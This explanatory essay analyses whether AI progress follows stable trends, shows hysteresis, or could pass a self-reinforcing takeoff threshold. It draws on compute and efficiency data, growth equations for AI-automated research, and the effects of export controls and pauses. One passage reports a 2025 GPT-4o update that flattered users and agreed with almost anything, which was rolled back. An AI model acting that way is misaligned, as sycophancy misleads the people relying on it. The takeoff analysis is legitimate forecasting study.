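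The clearest departures from trend so far have been upwards, and they have lasted. Epoch AI found that the best index score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. It also found that time horizons grew 40% faster from October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. If the old trend had been a stable state, progress should have slowed until capability returned to that trend.

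The stable trend itself may have moved when training methods changed, but if it is allowed to move whenever progress departs from it, no record could be evidence against it. The measures also differ on when the trend moved. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The capability index did not speed up by nearly as large a factor.

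Steady growth in training compute could explain the steady trend more simply. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, note that time horizons and training compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and they model growth in one as proportional to growth in the other. If that model is right, capability grew steadily because developers kept raising compute at a steady rate, and its growth would slow if they stopped.

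The multiplier also depends on the scale used to measure the lead. Suppose the trend in time horizons rises from 10 hours to 20 between one generation and the next. A model with a horizon of 11 hours is 10% above trend. If half of that percentage lead survives, its successor is 5% above trend, at 21 hours. The multiplier is then 0.5 in percent but 1 in hours, because the lead is still one hour. This ambiguity doesn't arise at a true fixed point, where one hour is the same percentage in every generation.

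No scale is clearly the right one. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure has units that represent the same amount of improvement throughout its range. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that increasing an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The frontier could therefore seem to return to its trend on one scale but not on another.

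### Training compute against capability

With hysteresis, capability at a given level of training compute would be higher when compute is falling than when it is rising. The record superficially resembles this pattern because the compute needed for a given score keeps shrinking. Ho and colleagues estimate that it falls about sixfold a year, so a capability that took 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.8 × 10²⁴ two years later.

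Other estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older figure of threefold a year for pretraining and finds 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025.

| Fall in required compute per year | Operations needed two years after 10²⁶ |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 16-fold | 3.9 × 10²³ |
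| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²² |

The highest estimates of efficiency gains partly reflect the model they start from. If the first model to reach some score wasted compute, the next one to reach it will look like a huge advance in efficiency.

Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. He thinks algorithmic progress has contributed more than compute to the recent growth in capability.

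This can imitate hysteresis. Suppose a developer raises compute from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations over one year and cuts it back to 10²⁵ over the next, while its methods become six times as efficient each year. The last column gives the compute the original methods would have needed for the same result.

| Time | Actual compute | Equivalent with the original methods |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
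| After one year | 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| After two years | 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ |

The tenfold cut reduces the developer's equivalent compute by only 40%, so when it is back at 10²⁵ it can train a far better model than it could the first time. The path down lies well above the path up, as in a system with two stable states.

But the researchers' accumulated knowledge is a third variable, and it shifts the whole curve, as Upstage's better design did. For any given compute and knowledge, this developer still gets only one level of capability. A second stable state would require something like two developers with the same knowledge and compute whose successive models stayed far apart in capability.

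Changing the speed of the round trip would also help distinguish the explanations. With a fold, the loop keeps a minimum width however slowly compute changes, because the jumps up and down happen at different levels of compute. If capability lags behind compute, the loop shrinks as the trip gets slower. If knowledge is growing, a slower trip widens the loop, and a two-month trip would leave almost no loop because methods would improve by only about 35%.

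OpenAI's record shows a real round trip in pretraining loss, but not in compute. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the losses, and 机器之心 lists them alongside the capability scores. The models are in order of release, and a lower loss is better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
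| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

The loss improved with GPT-4.5 and then returned almost to its old level with o3, yet o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. OpenAI had already gained 15.5 of those points with o1, before GPT-4.5 appeared and with no improvement in the loss. The o1 score therefore rules out hysteresis, which someone might suspect from the other three models alone. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

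Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, give an idea of how large this third variable is. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov fitted the index scores of 19 such models to their pretraining loss and release date. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the overall rate of 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models.

The record also doesn't show what happens when a frontier developer really cuts back on compute. The figure of 10²⁶ is for a single training run, and the word "most" in the statement allows for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov notes that the statement is consistent with the largest Claude models having used more. Developers also use compute to run experiments and generate data, and Kaplan still calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research.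 Knowledge also depends on past compute, which made the experiments behind it possible, and economists describe that feedback with growth equations.

### Export controls and the lag of open-weight models

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, revising the rules several times. Because this is a lasting change in conditions rather than a brief push, even a full recovery by Chinese developers would not show that a system returns to its old state when left alone. It could still show whether developers that fall behind tend to be pulled back towards the leaders.

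*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days each major open-weight model trails the first publicly available proprietary model to reach the same score.

| Open-weight model | Country | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | US | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 days |
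| Amazon Ergo | US | 175 days |

The lag is a better candidate for a stable state than frontier capability, because it stayed between about two and six months while the frontier advanced a long way. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the average at about four months. A restoring force is easy to imagine, since a developer that is far behind can adopt published methods or distil stronger models, while one that has caught up has to make its own discoveries.

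Between releases, the lag grows with each day that passes. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4, 2026 and 93 days behind on December 3. The lag shrinks only when a developer publishes a better model, which takes deliberate work. The range of lags also looks narrower than it is, because few people would count a model that was two years behind as a major release. Part of the lag is also a business decision. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, was already selling access to K3.1 Pro on October 23 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), 12 days before it released the weights.

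The effect of the export controls is hard to estimate from these figures because Raschka's data start in May 2024, well after the first controls, so there is no earlier period for comparison. Ergo came from an American company that can buy the restricted chips, yet it was further behind than any of the Chinese models, so access to chips can't be the only thing that sets the lag. Even so, Chinese developers might have been closer to the frontier, or ahead of it, without the controls.

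A shortage of compute may also have effects that model quality scores don't measure. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity.

### Weak releases, a withdrawn update and a pause

GPT-4.5 scored 5.5 points lower than o1, and OpenAI's next model in the table, o3, scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5. The pretraining loss of o3 was close to GPT-4o's, and o3's high score came largely from more reinforcement learning, not from repairing GPT-4.5. Most charts of the frontier leave out GPT-4.5 because they include a model only if it was the best so far when it came out. These charts can show a setback only as a delay before the next record.

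The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update is a clearer case of repair. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated the model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything they wrote. Within days, OpenAI brought back an earlier version. The updated model was not drifting back towards its old behaviour. OpenAI could undo the change completely because it had kept the old weights.

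If the system includes OpenAI's staff and users, their complaints and the rollback act as a restoring force. But this force depends on somebody noticing the problem, and a slight increase in flattery might have stayed in place for months. The return rate for small changes could therefore be close to zero, even in a company that corrects large mistakes within days.

A more direct test of the trend has just begun. 机器之心 reports that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. At 16.6 points a year, a six-week delay amounts to about 1.9 points. That is small compared with the uncertainty in a single model's score. Epoch AI's range for Gemini 3 Pro, for example, is 151.5 to 158.4.

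Even a visible recovery would be ambiguous. Researchers keep learning during a pause, so the delayed training run may start with better methods, and later models could then partly catch up without any pull towards the old trend. Anthropic could also deliberately work faster afterwards to make up for the delay.

### Changes with no way back

Hysteresis makes a change hard to reverse, but not impossible. The bare pasture recovers once the herd is small enough. A developer, however, cannot undo the release of a model's weights. Moonshot could delete Kimi K3.1 Pro from its own servers, but not the copies other people had downloaded. This kind of irreversibility can occur without a fold or a second stable state.

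Published weights set a minimum level of capability that people can obtain. Later open-weight releases can raise this minimum, and withdrawing a model cannot lower it as long as someone keeps a copy. If every company had withdrawn its proprietary models on December 3, 2026, the best remaining model would have matched the best proprietary model of 93 days earlier, by Raschka's measure.

The use of those copies is more reversible, since large models need a lot of computing capacity to run. If chips became scarce, fewer people could use Kimi K3.1 Pro, and use could grow again once chips were available. The knowledge behind a model falls in between. Published methods are about as hard to take back as published weights, but a company can lose unpublished methods when the people who understand them leave.

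## Economic models of AI development as a self-reinforcing process

A developer's algorithms, training code, tools, skilled staff and chips outlast every model it trains, so they carry a state from one model to the next even when each network starts from random weights. Economists have an equation for how this stock of resources grows. They use it mainly to study whether AI could set off runaway progress, but it also implies how the stock changes after a setback.

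### The growth equation and its restoring force

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI research, it says

growth rate of A = θA^(−b)R^k

A is software efficiency. If A doubles, developers need half as much compute for the same result. R is research effort, θ sets the overall speed, k measures how strongly progress responds to effort, and b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With b = 0.5, for example, progress slows to half its original speed once A has quadrupled, unless effort rises.

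If research effort grows at a steady rate n for reasons unrelated to A, such as hiring, progress settles at the growth rate g for which the rising difficulty, bg, cancels the rising effort, kn. This gives g = rn, where r = k/b is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once.

The return rate follows in a few lines, although the derivation below does not come from the economic literature. Let y be a small gap between ln A and its trend. A developer that is 1% behind has slightly easier ideas left to find, so its growth rate is b% higher than g. The gap therefore changes as

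dy/dt = −bg·y = −kn·y

and dies away at the rate kn. The restoring force is the supply of easy discoveries that a developer has not yet made. If effort triples every year (n = 1.10) and k and b are both 0.5, the return rate is 0.55 a year, and a gap halves in about 15 months.

This depends on effort keeping to its own schedule whatever happens to A. AI that does research breaks that assumption.

### When AI does the research

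Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling A doubles R because twice as many copies can run. A developer that is 1% behind still has easier ideas left, but now it also has 1% less research effort. The two effects oppose each other:

dy/dt = −(b − k)g·y

At a given growth rate, the return rate is proportional to b − k. It falls to zero when r reaches 1, and gaps widen when r is above 1.

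The same result has a simpler explanation. Nothing in this version of the equation depends on the calendar date, so a developer that loses three months stays three months behind its old path. The gap in ln A is roughly the delay multiplied by the current growth rate, so it shrinks if r is below 1, because growth slows, and widens if r is above 1, because growth accelerates.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) derives an equivalent threshold by a different method. He defines a reproduction number that compares the feedback from better AI with the rising difficulty of research. In the simple case above, this number equals r. He also includes the delay before an improvement takes effect in a successor model. The delay does not move the threshold, but it limits how fast the process can move on either side of it. When research is very fast compared with the development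 cycle, a gap is multiplied by about r in each cycle, so r acts as the multiplier of a generation map.

A keeps growing on both sides of r = 1, ever more slowly below it and ever faster above it. No stable state vanishes when the multiplier r crosses 1, so the crossing is not a fold. If r rises from 0.9 to 1.1 and then falls back, growth speeds up and then slows down again. A stays higher than it would have been because the discoveries remain known, but the system does not get stuck in either regime.

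The slowing down might also be hard to see. If the stock of chips grows at a steady rate m, the growth rate of A settles at km/(b − k), which rises towards infinity as r approaches 1, much like the stable prediction in the video-platform loop. The return rate near that settled growth rate is km, however close r is to 1. Recovery is slow only while growth is still accelerating towards its new rate.

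### Estimates of r

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) collected estimates of r from several fields. They use "software intelligence explosion" to mean accelerating progress on a fixed stock of hardware.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 |
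| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is a rough estimate that divides a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. The image-recognition estimate is more careful, but it still ranges from 0.8 to 2.4.

Eth and Davidson raised these figures to between 1 and 4, because the figures leave out improvements made after the main training and improvements that give models new abilities. They then cut the range to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. In their model, which has k = 1, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last at r = 0.7 and 37% less time at r = 3. They put the chance of an explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that hardware stops growing once AI can fully automate the research and that people do not intervene.

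All but one of the estimates in the table come from Epoch AI. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) describe Epoch's methods in *Estimating Idea Production*. A later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, also relies heavily on Epoch's estimates, so its agreement with Eth and Davidson is not independent evidence.

### The dispute over compute

The estimates of r come from a period when researchers' compute was growing every year. If bigger experiments produced some of the improvement in algorithms, crediting all of it to researchers overstates r for a loop in which the number of researchers grows but compute does not.

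In a simple model, research effort is a mixture of labour and experimental compute, with labour carrying a share s of the weight, so doubling labour alone multiplies effort by 2^s. If AI multiplies only the labour, the threshold is sr = 1. With equal weights (s = 1/2), r would have to exceed 2, the top of Eth and Davidson's range. If labour and experiments are poor substitutes, s falls as labour becomes abundant. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well one replaces the other, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

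Eth and Davidson think developers could work around a shortage of computing power. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Eth and Davidson concede that experiments on more advanced models may have to be larger to be informative. Past researchers could also make easy discoveries each time hardware reached a new scale, which would not happen with a fixed stock of chips.

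Training time could also slow the process. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. Training time would then delay an explosion without preventing it, but only if developers use part of every efficiency gain to shorten runs.

Uneven progress could also end a spurt. Cunningham and colleagues describe two necessary processes whose compute requirements add up, where AI improves only one. If each process uses half the compute, even reducing the improved one's requirement to zero would only halve the total.

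They also tried to measure the strength of the whole loop as it stands, with people still doing much of the work. They multiplied the 6.5 points that models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index when ln A rises by 1 by the rise in research productivity per point and by r. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product exceeds 1. They took r as 1, since efficiency and effort both seem to have tripled each year, so for the product to exceed 1, each point would have to raise productivity by more than about 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9%.

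That conclusion could change with the estimate of the yearly efficiency gain, and those estimates differ widely. The table changes only this estimate and keeps the original values for the other numbers. The last column compares the return rate, (1 − loop strength)bg, with what it would be if AI did not contribute to research.

| Efficiency gain per year | r | Strength of the loop | Return rate left |
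|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 0.59 | 41% |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 1.23 | none, gaps widen |

Ho and colleagues estimated the sixfold figure from the record of frontier models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate of tenfold. Either they are wrong that the loop is on the safe side of the threshold, or the higher efficiency estimates are wrong, and there isn't enough public data to tell which. They themselves report that the loop has been getting stronger.

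### How much research AI already does

OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, without help, its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

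A completion rate does not directly measure how much agents speed up research. If agents did 46% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1.85 times as fast. The feedback loop also depends on how much the agents' share of the work rises with each improvement in the models, which can't be worked out from a single completion rate.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most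 of the evidence METR found most informative.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubled pace of AI progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' productivity, because algorithms are only one source of capability and labour is only one input to algorithms. She estimates that labour had to become four to nine times as productive to double the pace, and perhaps ten times as productive by now to sustain it. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

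Her point about keeping the pace matters for r. In the earlier example with k and b at 0.5, a one-off fourfold jump in effort doubles the speed of progress. If effort then goes back to tripling each year, the pace falls to 1.4 times its old level after one year and 1.2 times after two, as easy ideas run out. A doubled pace is therefore compatible with a loop well below the threshold. A pace that kept rising while staff and compute grew no faster than before would count against that reading.

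### Claims about a takeoff threshold

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares AI progress to a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction dies out if each neutron produces slightly less than one new neutron on average and runs away if it produces slightly more, even though the individual collisions don't change at the threshold.

This is a good analogy for r = 1 and shows why such a threshold need not involve hysteresis. Control rods stop the chain reaction by bringing the number back below one. A drop in r below one would likewise end the acceleration, although the discoveries would remain, unlike the neutrons.

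The same page cites human evolution as evidence. Human brains are three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains and built from much the same parts, yet only humans have been to the moon. This comparison gives little evidence about whether AI research feeds on itself, because ability could rise steeply with brain size without any feedback. The page acknowledges that nobody knows where a threshold for AI would lie.

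In Burtsev's model, two developers can together cross the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration even if neither would alone, so someone looking at only one company could miss it. For example, if each has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own work and gains another 0.4 from the other's discoveries, the combined number is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1. The model also allows the acceleration to end by itself as the remaining ideas get harder.

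The June 2026 preprint *A Unified Framework for Single- and Double-Fold Tipping* models AI takeoff as a system with a fold. It takes a cubic equation whose variable originally stood for a temperature disturbance and relabels that variable as AI capability. A steadily rising outside force, such as compute, pushes the system past the fold. In one version, capability then becomes infinite in a finite time, and in another it levels off at a higher stable state.

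The paper presents this as an analogy and does not fit it to data. The lower stable state comes from an assumed damping term, which the paper interprets as the difficulty of advancing AI. But damping in the equation shrinks capability when the outside force weakens, whereas difficulty normally slows discovery without undoing it. This is why the economic equation has no lower stable state.

This would change if knowledge decayed without upkeep. In an invented example, A grows at the rate 0.1√A − 0.2 a year, where the second term represents losses from departing staff and ageing code. A shrinks if it is below 4 and grows faster and faster if it is above 4. If ideas also ran out at high A, growth would stop at an upper stable state, and the system could have a real fold. The growth estimates above include no such loss, so they cannot be used to tell whether AI development is close to this case.

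### Lock-in by adoption

Economists have a better-developed argument for the lasting effects of history on which technology people adopt. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), W. Brian Arthur considers two technologies, A and B, that become more useful as more people use them. Half of all adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order.

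Suppose each adopter values their preferred technology 10 points more than the other, and every earlier adopter of a technology adds one point to its value. At first everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead over B moves up or down by one at random. Once A leads by more than 10, even people who prefer B choose A, and the lead only grows. One technology or the other reaches such a lead after 121 adopters on average. If they start even, each is equally likely to win, but a technology that is ahead by 5 wins 73% of the time.

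Both outcomes are stable under identical conditions, and chance decides between them. Reversing the result gets harder with every adopter. When A leads by 100 adopters, B has to improve by more than 90 points to win back even the people who prefer it. Without the benefit from earlier adopters, both technologies would survive.

Sara Hooker applies a similar idea to AI in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She argues that a research idea often succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks, whose essential methods existed by the end of the 1980s but succeeded widely only after 2010, when researchers ran them on graphics chips designed for video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, researchers did comparable work with two processor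 cores and four graphics chips.

Today's chips and software suit today's networks, which attracts more researchers to those networks and gives chip makers more reason to design for them. An alternative could therefore look worse than it is. But Hooker's evidence is a set of case histories, which can't show which idea would have won in the 1990s if the chips had been different.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis are the best-known critics of stories about lock-in. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) they examined the claim that the QWERTY keyboard layout survives only through lock-in, although the rival Dvorak layout is faster. They found that the main study in favour of Dvorak was badly controlled and that August Dvorak had probably been involved in it. A 1956 government study found no benefit in retraining typists.

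Liebowitz and Margolis's later *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (1995) distinguishes three cases that people often confuse. An early choice may persist and do no harm. It may turn out badly although nobody could have known it would. Or people may have stuck with an inferior option when a worthwhile switch was available. Only the third is a market failure, and Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that anyone has documented a convincing case of it, because the owner of a better technology can profit by paying early users to switch.

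The objection is strong against claims of waste but much weaker against claims of hysteresis. A country that drives on the left cannot gradually switch to the right, even though both work equally well. For AI, the objection suggests that a much better kind of network would eventually find a sponsor. The history of neural networks fits that, but it also shows that finding one can take two decades.

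### Catch-up after a pause

These arguments all bear on what a pause would do, which is now a practical question. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily, and Anthropic has since delayed a pretraining run.

In this example, all software research stops for a year. As before, effort normally triples every year and k and b are both 0.5, so A would also have tripled without the pause. The table shows A after the pause in two cases.

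| Years after the pause | Effort returns to its old path: A relative to trend | Remaining delay | Effort resumes where it stopped: A relative to trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 12 months | 33% |
| 1 | 57% | 6 months | 33% |
| 2 | 74% | 3 months | 33% |
| 4 | 91% | 1 month | 33% |

Ideas are equally hard to find in both cases. The disagreement is over whether R changes with calendar time or only once research resumes. Whether a lasting delay counts as a loss depends on the purpose of the pause, since people who want more time for safety work would prefer the outcome in the last column.

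Those who expect catch-up assume that factories keep making chips, companies keep their staff, and researchers keep thinking. Chips can pile up during a pause, but unused computing time is lost. A ban on only large training runs would still allow small experiments, and the GPT-4 forecasts suggest that researchers can learn a good deal from them. Eth and Davidson warn that freezing hardware would not stop progress at once. They calculate from their model that if AI had fully automated the research and software's first doubling took a month, software would still improve about 30-fold in a year at r = 0.7.

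The case for a lasting loss assumes that research effort depends on progress. If AI does the research, weaker AI means less research, and at r = 1 or more the gap never closes. Money can create the same dependence, because better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that the leading companies are currently financed more by outside investors than by customers, so the effect of a pause would depend heavily on whether investors expected it to end. They also quote a figure from OpenAI that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, which is the clearest sign that effort is coming to depend on AI.

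Hooker's history partly supports each side. The ideas behind neural networks survived long neglect, and researchers exploited them quickly once suitable chips arrived, as we would expect if unused ideas accumulate. But the field did not recover the progress it might have made in the meantime, and it then built its tools around the chips it happened to have.

A developer that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals. In Arthur's model, this matters most while no developer has a large lead, because a few months of lost customers could then decide the outcome. Liebowitz and Margolis would answer that the developer can win customers back with a better model or a lower price. It can also learn from what its rivals publish, as open-weight developers do.

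Public reactions could also stabilize the pace of progress. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might demand barriers when progress seems too fast and remove them when it seems too slow, much as governments tightened and relaxed restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Progress could then stay near steady growth even if r would otherwise be well above 1. This restoring force would act on the speed of progress and would not make up for the months lost to a pause.

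No industry-wide pause has yet tested any of this. To learn from one, researchers would need to track effort separately from capability, since the two sides disagree about effort. Cunningham and colleagues have asked companies to publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and AI agents. They found no public data on spending on agents.
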